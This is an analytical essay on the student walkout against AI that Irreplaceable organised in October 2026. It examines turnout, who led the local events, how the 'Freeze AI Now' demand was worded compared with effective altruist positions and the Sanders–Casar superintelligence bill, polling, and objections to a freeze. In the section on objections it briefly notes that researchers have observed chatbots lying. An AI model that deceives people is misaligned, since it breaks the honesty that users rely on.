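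Students were making such complaints in public before Irreplaceable existed. On 8 May, graduates at the University of Central Florida booed a property executive who praised AI in a commencement speech, and some yelled "AI sucks" (404 Media, *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’*). They could do this without an organiser. On 10 August, 18 days before Irreplaceable's launch, students protested outside OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington. Common Dreams (2026) quoted a complaint there that their generation had no guarantee of jobs after college or of clean drinking water. Somebody must have organised that protest, so it doesn't prove the anger was spontaneous, but it shows that students would turn out against an AI company before Irreplaceable called them.

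Students can dislike AI and still use it. ThePrint (2026) cites an April Gallup study in which 57 per cent of American college students used AI for coursework at least weekly, and about one in five used it daily. That may help explain the modest crowds. A student who resents AI may still feel unable to keep up without it, and may also have coursework due on the day of the walkout.

It is less clear who led the local events. An employee of Irreplaceable led the one in San Francisco. The Massachusetts AI Action Network was the local sponsor in Boston, and Boston 25 News attributed its details to unnamed "organizers". News 12 credited Irreplaceable with organising the protest nationally and did not identify a student leader at Purchase or Fordham. Students may have planned those two walkouts themselves, with coaching by phone, but they received little credit for it.

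Some campuses already had groups that a recruiter could have approached. At the University of Michigan, which was on Irreplaceable's list, librarians, academics, other staff and students had been meeting since autumn 2024 as part of what they called "AI resistance". In *Resisting AI Solutionism through Workplace Collective Action*, Zheng, Huber and colleagues (2025) write that their coalition formed in response to budget cuts and the threat that AI would replace workers. It held a public workshop to question the idea that the university had to adopt AI. It is not known whether any of its members joined the October walkout. If they did, Irreplaceable would have given an existing group a date and a slogan rather than created a new group.

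MIT, also on the list, advertised a workshop series on shaping AI policy through collective action. MIT said participants would work on state campaigns, including one to pass new rules on AI and another against the governor's decision to give ChatGPT to the whole executive branch. Students who had taken part probably wouldn't have needed an outsider to tell them that AI was a political issue.

Campus groups can also start with a prompt from staff. The Ithacan, the student newspaper of Ithaca College in New York, reported on IC-GPT ("Ithaca College Get People Together"), a club that opposes generative AI in the classroom with colouring pages and henna. The club grew out of a thought exercise in a writing seminar, where the teacher had invited students to consider how the college was promoting AI. Few people would call the club fake because a member of staff prompted it, since the students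 took the idea and made something of it. The fairest test for the walkouts that Irreplaceable prompted is whether students did the same there.

### What turnout can and cannot show

Turnout can't settle whether the movement existed, though critics can cite the small crowds as proof that it didn't and sympathisers can cite the 50 sites in seven weeks as proof that it did. Turnout measures how many people were willing to come on one day, not who started the campaign or who keeps it going. The walkout that pupils at Rosamond High School ran themselves drew dozens, and so did the event at Purchase, which had a national sponsor.

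A large crowd would not have proved much about the walkout's origins either. With enough money for advertising, a famous speaker and buses, a national organisation can fill a square with people who sincerely agree with it but had no part in planning the event. If 100,000 students had walked out on 20 October, that would have shown that Irreplaceable's cause was popular, but Wise could still have asked who paid for the organisers.

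The small crowds are evidence against the idea that Irreplaceable paid its protesters. At the $60 a head that Entergy's actors got, doubling the San Francisco rally would have cost about $1,440, less than one organiser earned in a week. A group willing to fake a crowd would surely have done it there, with a photographer present. The small crowds are also evidence against the description on Irreplaceable's website of an existing "people-powered movement". If thousands of committed supporters had been waiting on campuses for a walkout, seven weeks of professional recruitment should have brought out more than two dozen people in the city where the AI companies are based.

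Turnout is much weaker evidence of opinion. In its job notice, Irreplaceable wrote that nearly half of people aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good. If that is right and Purchase is typical, well over a thousand students there would agree, and perhaps one in thirty of them walked out. Most people with a political opinion never attend a protest about it, so the low turnout does not show that the other students were content.

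Comparing turnout over time would be more informative. The crowds in San Francisco were about the same size on 17 September and 20 October, although by the later date extinction warnings from people inside the AI companies had been in the news for more than a month. This suggests neither the warnings nor Irreplaceable's campaign had yet moved many new people to protest there. There is no earlier count for campuses, so the October turnout can only serve as a baseline for the next walkout.

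### After the walkout

The other half of the test is whether students kept going, which the length of the organisers' contracts bears on. The six-week contracts would have run out on about 13 October, a week before the walkout, and the eight-week ones a week after it. Unless the group extended them, its campus organisers would all have finished before the midterm elections on 3 November, although Irreplaceable had presented the walkout as a prelude to voting. Student leaders who had weekly calls with a coach in September could have been without one by November.

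Short contracts are common in American politics, where campaigns hire staff for a single election, but they suit an event better than a movement. Sunrise Movement wanted its school organisers to support existing hubs and build their membership over several years, and to teach at a summer camp for students. Irreplaceable may have planned to hand its campuses over to permanent staff or to partners with student members, but it did not mention this in the notice.

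Irreplaceable's activity in November and early December is hard to trace. If it held a second national action or kept the new campus groups together, neither attracted much attention. A lull after an election would not be surprising, and the next stage of its plan, the coalition, was not due until 2027. The group does not appear to have said how many people signed its petition or asked for texts, so it is hard to judge how well the walkout worked as a way to recruit.

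The clearest sign that students had made the campaign their own would be a protest they called without a paid coach, on a date they chose. As of early December, six weeks after the walkout, there is no record of such a protest by the groups that Irreplaceable recruited. It is too soon to conclude that there won't be one. The coalition at Michigan had been going for most of a year before Zheng and colleagues wrote about it, and few people outside the university would have known it existed.

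## Whose demand the freeze was

The demand for a freeze came from Irreplaceable. Its staff chose the tactic and decided to ask for a pause before they recruited student leaders, and students had no evident part in the wording. Critics suspect that the staff were passing on a policy effective altruists already wanted. One way to check is to compare the demand's wording with the many things effective altruists have written about what they want, much of which differs from what the walkout asked for.

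### The wording of the demand

On its walkout page, Irreplaceable gave the demand as "Freeze AI Now" and added that it was time for "the people to determine the future of AI, not big tech CEOs". A button marked "Sign the demand" led to a separate petition, which may have gone into more detail, but students could sign up for the walkout and take part without opening it.

A fuller version of the demand appeared in an invitation to a workshop at MIT a week before the walkout, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026). According to the invitation, participants would help organise a walkout demanding a pause in AI development until there was a plan for "safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". Boston 25 News described the demand as a national freeze with more public oversight, and KQED as a pause so that the public and Congress could set guardrails for how companies develop and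 use AI.

These versions share a general idea but leave most of the details open. Taken literally, "AI development" covers both a graduate student training a small program to spot tumours and OpenAI training its next flagship model. It might also cover a security fix to an existing chatbot. Laws aimed at the most powerful systems usually set a threshold for which models they cover, and California's SB 1047 based its threshold on the computing power and money used to train a model. The walkout's organisers set no such threshold in their publicity.

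It is also unclear who was supposed to stop. KQED reported a demand on Congress, which would have to pass a law, but the San Francisco protesters took the demand to OpenAI, which could halt its own work without a new law. The end date is even less clear. A committee could write "a plan" in a month, but Irreplaceable's timetable for binding federal rules ran to 2030, so the freeze could last a few weeks or more than three years, depending on which would end it.

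The campaign that Irreplaceable held up as its model had a precise proposal behind its slogan. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recounts that the defence analyst Randall Forsberg published a four-page call for a nuclear freeze in 1980. Her proposal was for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Activists then put the idea on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts that Ronald Reagan carried, and 59 per cent of voters approved it. Those voters had a much better idea of what they were supporting than someone who signed up to "Freeze AI Now".

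### From a slowdown to a freeze

In August, Irreplaceable asked for binding rules by 2030 and for "a slowdown" that would stop only AI that poses existential risks. Companies could continue development until the rules were in place. In October, it wanted development to stop before the rules were in place, and it no longer limited the demand to the most dangerous systems.

The three conditions in the MIT invitation still closely match the group's original aims. Public oversight corresponds to "a say", shared benefits to "a stake", and safety to the purpose of the slowdown. The organisers had turned what they hoped to win by 2030 into conditions for letting AI development resume.

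The change was also less sudden than it appears on the website. Irreplaceable had already asked for a pause in its advertisement for organisers, so within days of its launch the group was using a mild demand for its long-term plan and a much stronger one for the protest.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*), the day of the Protos report. In a statement from Sanders's office, Casar complained that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". The two unveiled the legislation itself on 23 September.

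The bill combines a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence with a temporary pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

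The pause would cover other "advanced" AI, a term the summary does not define. It would last until a new cabinet-level department was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing the legal right to exist.

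The bill's proposal is much more complete than the walkout's because it specifies who must stop and what would end the pause. Irreplaceable quoted Sanders on its walkout page and linked the quotation to the bill's announcement, but the demand advertised there did not name the bill. Students could reasonably have taken "freeze" to mean the bill's pause or something far wider.

### The September warnings

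On 8 September, five days after the announcement, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of the chance of extinction the same day. Leo Gao of OpenAI followed on 10 September, Dario Amodei on the 12th and Sam Altman on the 14th.

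None of the five asked for a freeze in the lines Irreplaceable quoted. Gao and Amodei wanted to go slower, and the others gave warnings without proposing a policy. The quotations are good evidence that people who build AI are worried about it, but they are not endorsements of the walkout's demand.

The warnings moved some members of the public to write to Congress. On 10 September, a Resistbot user called Mariah started the petition *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, which cited Coxon and gathered more than 1,500 signatures. It called for regulation but did not mention a freeze, so people alarmed by the news did not automatically adopt Irreplaceable's position.

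### Whether these events changed the demand

Irreplaceable was already recruiting for a walkout to pause AI before the bill was announced or the warnings came out, so it didn't get the idea from either. Sanders and Casar announced the bill before Coxon resigned, so the warnings didn't prompt it.

The events may still have affected the wording. The web address of the "Freeze AI Now" petition is labelled September 2026, so the group probably chose the slogan that month, when the warnings were in the news. By mid-October it had devoted much of the walkout page to those warnings. Nobody at Irreplaceable appears to have explained the change, and the timing alone can't prove that the warnings prompted it, though it would be natural for organisers to ask for more when Amodei and Altman were sounding alarmed.

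The word "freeze" may also have come from someone the group knew. Lovely's article urging AI campaigners to copy the nuclear freeze appeared in *The Nation* on 25 September, and Lovely had been billed to speak with Phil Aroneanu at an Irreplaceable event that autumn. The article and the walkout page both featured the 1982 march in New York. Lovely and the organisers may have got the comparison from one another, in either direction, or they could have reached it separately, since it is well known on the American left.

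### What effective altruists want from AI policy

Effective altruists have argued about a pause since at least the spring of 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Supporters of a pause argue that nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than people, and that companies racing one another won't take the time to find out. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum that September, the researcher Nora Belrose replied that a pause would probably backfire. She argued that researchers learn how to make AI safe by working on capable models, and that a halt would deprive them of better ones. She added that development might move to less careful countries, and that chips and ideas would accumulate during the pause, so AI could improve very suddenly when it ended.

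Others in the movement prefer regulation without a pause. They think politicians will accept only so many restrictions, and that a halt would be most useful later, when AI is closer to being dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, favoured a version of this in which companies test their models and promise in advance to stop if they find a danger they can't contain. He later joined Anthropic, as other effective altruists had. Those who take such jobs argue that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should take part. Critics within the movement answer that those who do so lend talent and respectability to the race to build it.

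The campaign group PauseAI comes closest to the walkout's position, but its *AI not just coming for your job* asks for a pause only on the most dangerous systems, until their builders can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. The group also planned to collect stories from workers, students and parents and to form coalitions with unions. Both PauseAI and Irreplaceable therefore tried to connect extinction with everyday grievances, which gives some support to critics who see a common strategy, although the two groups asked for different things.

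A march in San Francisco on 11 July is a better test, because some of its supporters later backed the walkout. Its demand, according to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), was that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing work on the most advanced models if all the other major companies credibly do the same. Announcing the march on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Trazzi said that he expected about 200 people from 13 groups and that the condition included China. He also quoted Scott Alexander's joke that participants were "about half from our conspiracy and half from random anti-data-center-type groups".

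Trazzi hoped to bring back speakers from an earlier protest, including David Krueger of Evitable. Evitable and Stop the AI Race, which both became partners in the October walkout, already had a carefully worded demand that answered the usual objection about China. Irreplaceable did not adopt it. If people from the AI safety world had been dictating the walkout's policy, they would probably have insisted on a demand closer to their own. Sloan, who admired the July demand for its elegance, would not have joined a march against AI in general. Irreplaceable, however, needed a slogan that nurses, climate activists and students could all repeat.

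| Proposal | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Irreplaceable's slowdown, August | AI that poses existential risks | No end date; binding rules due by 2030 |
| The walkout's freeze, October | AI development, not further defined | Until there is a plan for safety, oversight and shared benefits |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence and other advanced AI | Permanently for superintelligence; for the rest, until a new regulator has rules |
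| The July march | The most advanced models, if every major company agrees | Not specified |
| PauseAI | The most dangerous systems | Until their builders prove to independent evaluators that they are safe |

CAIS's published positions are further from a freeze than any of these. Its lobbying arm wanted to keep America ahead in AI. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They doubted that a moratorium would work, because armed forces want some of the abilities it would ban and no government could easily check that its rivals had stopped. They recommended that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to gain dominance through AI, while keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and continuing to compete. CAIS does not appear to have endorsed the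 walkout's demand, and doing so would have contradicted its director's published view.

### Disagreement over protest

Effective altruists have also disagreed about whether protests do any good. An October 2023 forum post, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, tried to persuade them in their own terms, calling attendance a "rare impact opportunity" because money and research could not substitute for people turning up in person. Nearly three years later, *You Should Come to The AI Protest* (Mehta, 2026) still addressed a hesitant audience. Before discussing his own doubts about this kind of action, Mehta assured readers that the July march would be legal and nonviolent, with a police escort throughout, and invited employees of the companies it targeted.

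The same hesitation was visible after the walkout. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), a report for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, found a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. On 2 December, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. A hunger strike hardly seems excessive if AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone within a decade, but an effective altruist could fear that an extreme protest would make the cause easier to dismiss and so fail to lower that risk. Leaving a lecture to stand outside with a sign was milder, but still more than many effective altruists were ready to do, so the walkout hardly reflected a settled view in the movement.

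### What Americans told pollsters

No pollster seems to have asked Americans about the walkout's demand, and the polls campaigners cite are mostly about other questions. *The AI Boom Is a Climate Bust* (Hertsgaard, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from the spring of 2026 in which 65 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their own community and 24 per cent supported one. A person could oppose a local data centre and still be content for OpenAI to train its next model in another state.

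Opposition to data centres had at least led to freezes. Hertsgaard counted about 100 communities in 14 states that had imposed moratoriums on building data centres. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a nationwide moratorium. Stopping construction is much easier to picture than stopping "AI development", and voters had shown they would support it in their own communities.

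*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, September 2026) cited a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute. It found that 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the rise. That concern helps explain why climate groups joined Irreplaceable, but cleaner power could satisfy people worried about emissions.

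A poll question closer to the walkout's demand dates from April 2023, when YouGov asked over 20,000 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It found 69 per cent in favour and 13 per cent against. YouGov had first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause, which probably raised support. People who accept a short, partial pause may not accept an open-ended halt, but the result does suggest that the idea was popular before Irreplaceable began to campaign for it.

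Young people are uneasy about AI, mainly because of work. In Harvard's youth poll of November 2025, 59 per cent of about 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Irreplaceable cites a figure in its own recruiting that nearly half of this age group think AI does more harm than good, but that figure measures a general attitude. Neither result shows that young people want AI development to stop. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI might prefer a tax on AI companies, or want to learn the tools before everyone else does.

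### The case against a freeze, and the replies

The usual objection to a freeze is that China would carry on. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was ahead "by a lot". If he was right about the lead, the United States could pause briefly and stay ahead. A pause that lasted until a new department had been created and had finished writing its rules would put that lead at greater risk.

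Sanders's answer is to negotiate. He told Cappelletti that Reagan had reached a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that "we can do that again now". The bill would make it American policy to seek an international ban on superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent other countries from developing it. But the pause at home would not wait for a treaty, and Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some in the industry objected for that reason. Forsberg avoided the problem in 1980 by asking both superpowers to stop together. The July marchers' condition also avoided it, but risked letting a single company keep all the others going by refusing. The objection is therefore strongest against a freeze by one country, and local television described the walkout's demand as "a national freeze".

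Some people who share Sanders's fears drew the same conclusion. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach a deal that both sides could verify.

Opponents also point to lost benefits, especially in medicine. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Doctors and researchers could also keep using existing models during a pause on new ones. But the bill may cover more than he suggested. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, and researchers have already observed ordinary chatbots lying. Some existing models also arguably match human performance on a broad range of tasks, and the new department would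 have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A court might read the definitions narrowly, but companies could not be sure that it would.

Effective altruists who give weight to the lives of future people have a more radical argument for accepting delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Few politicians would say that to the parent of a sick child, but most people would accept slower progress if the danger were real and the delay reduced it. Critics of a freeze dispute one or both of those conditions.

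Enforcement is the most practical difficulty. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a small city, so inspectors could find these sites. That would help them enforce a limited pause on the biggest projects. A freeze on all AI development would be much harder to enforce, because researchers can work out better methods on ordinary computers and later use them to train a powerful model with fewer chips. Long prison sentences might deter some people, but they would not help inspectors detect research on ordinary computers.

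The bill's pause could also be hard to end. It would last until the new department was operating, and an administration that disliked the department could leave it without staff or rules. The pause would then continue, even if nobody in Congress had meant it to last for years. The walkout's version has the same weakness, since anyone who thought the eventual plan inadequate could say the condition hadn't been met.

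### The bill in Congress

Six days after the walkout, a group called Action Now was still asking members of Congress to co-sponsor the bill. Its Resistbot petition, *No More Blank Checks for AI*, listed the bill as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, and paired it with a separate moratorium on new data centres. The petition had 86 signatures.

Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by early December. Cappelletti had thought from the start that it was unlikely to pass, because Republicans controlled Congress and had struggled to agree on much weaker rules for AI. Trump also opposed new limits. The bill would lapse if it did not pass before that Congress ended on 3 January 2027, and Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it.
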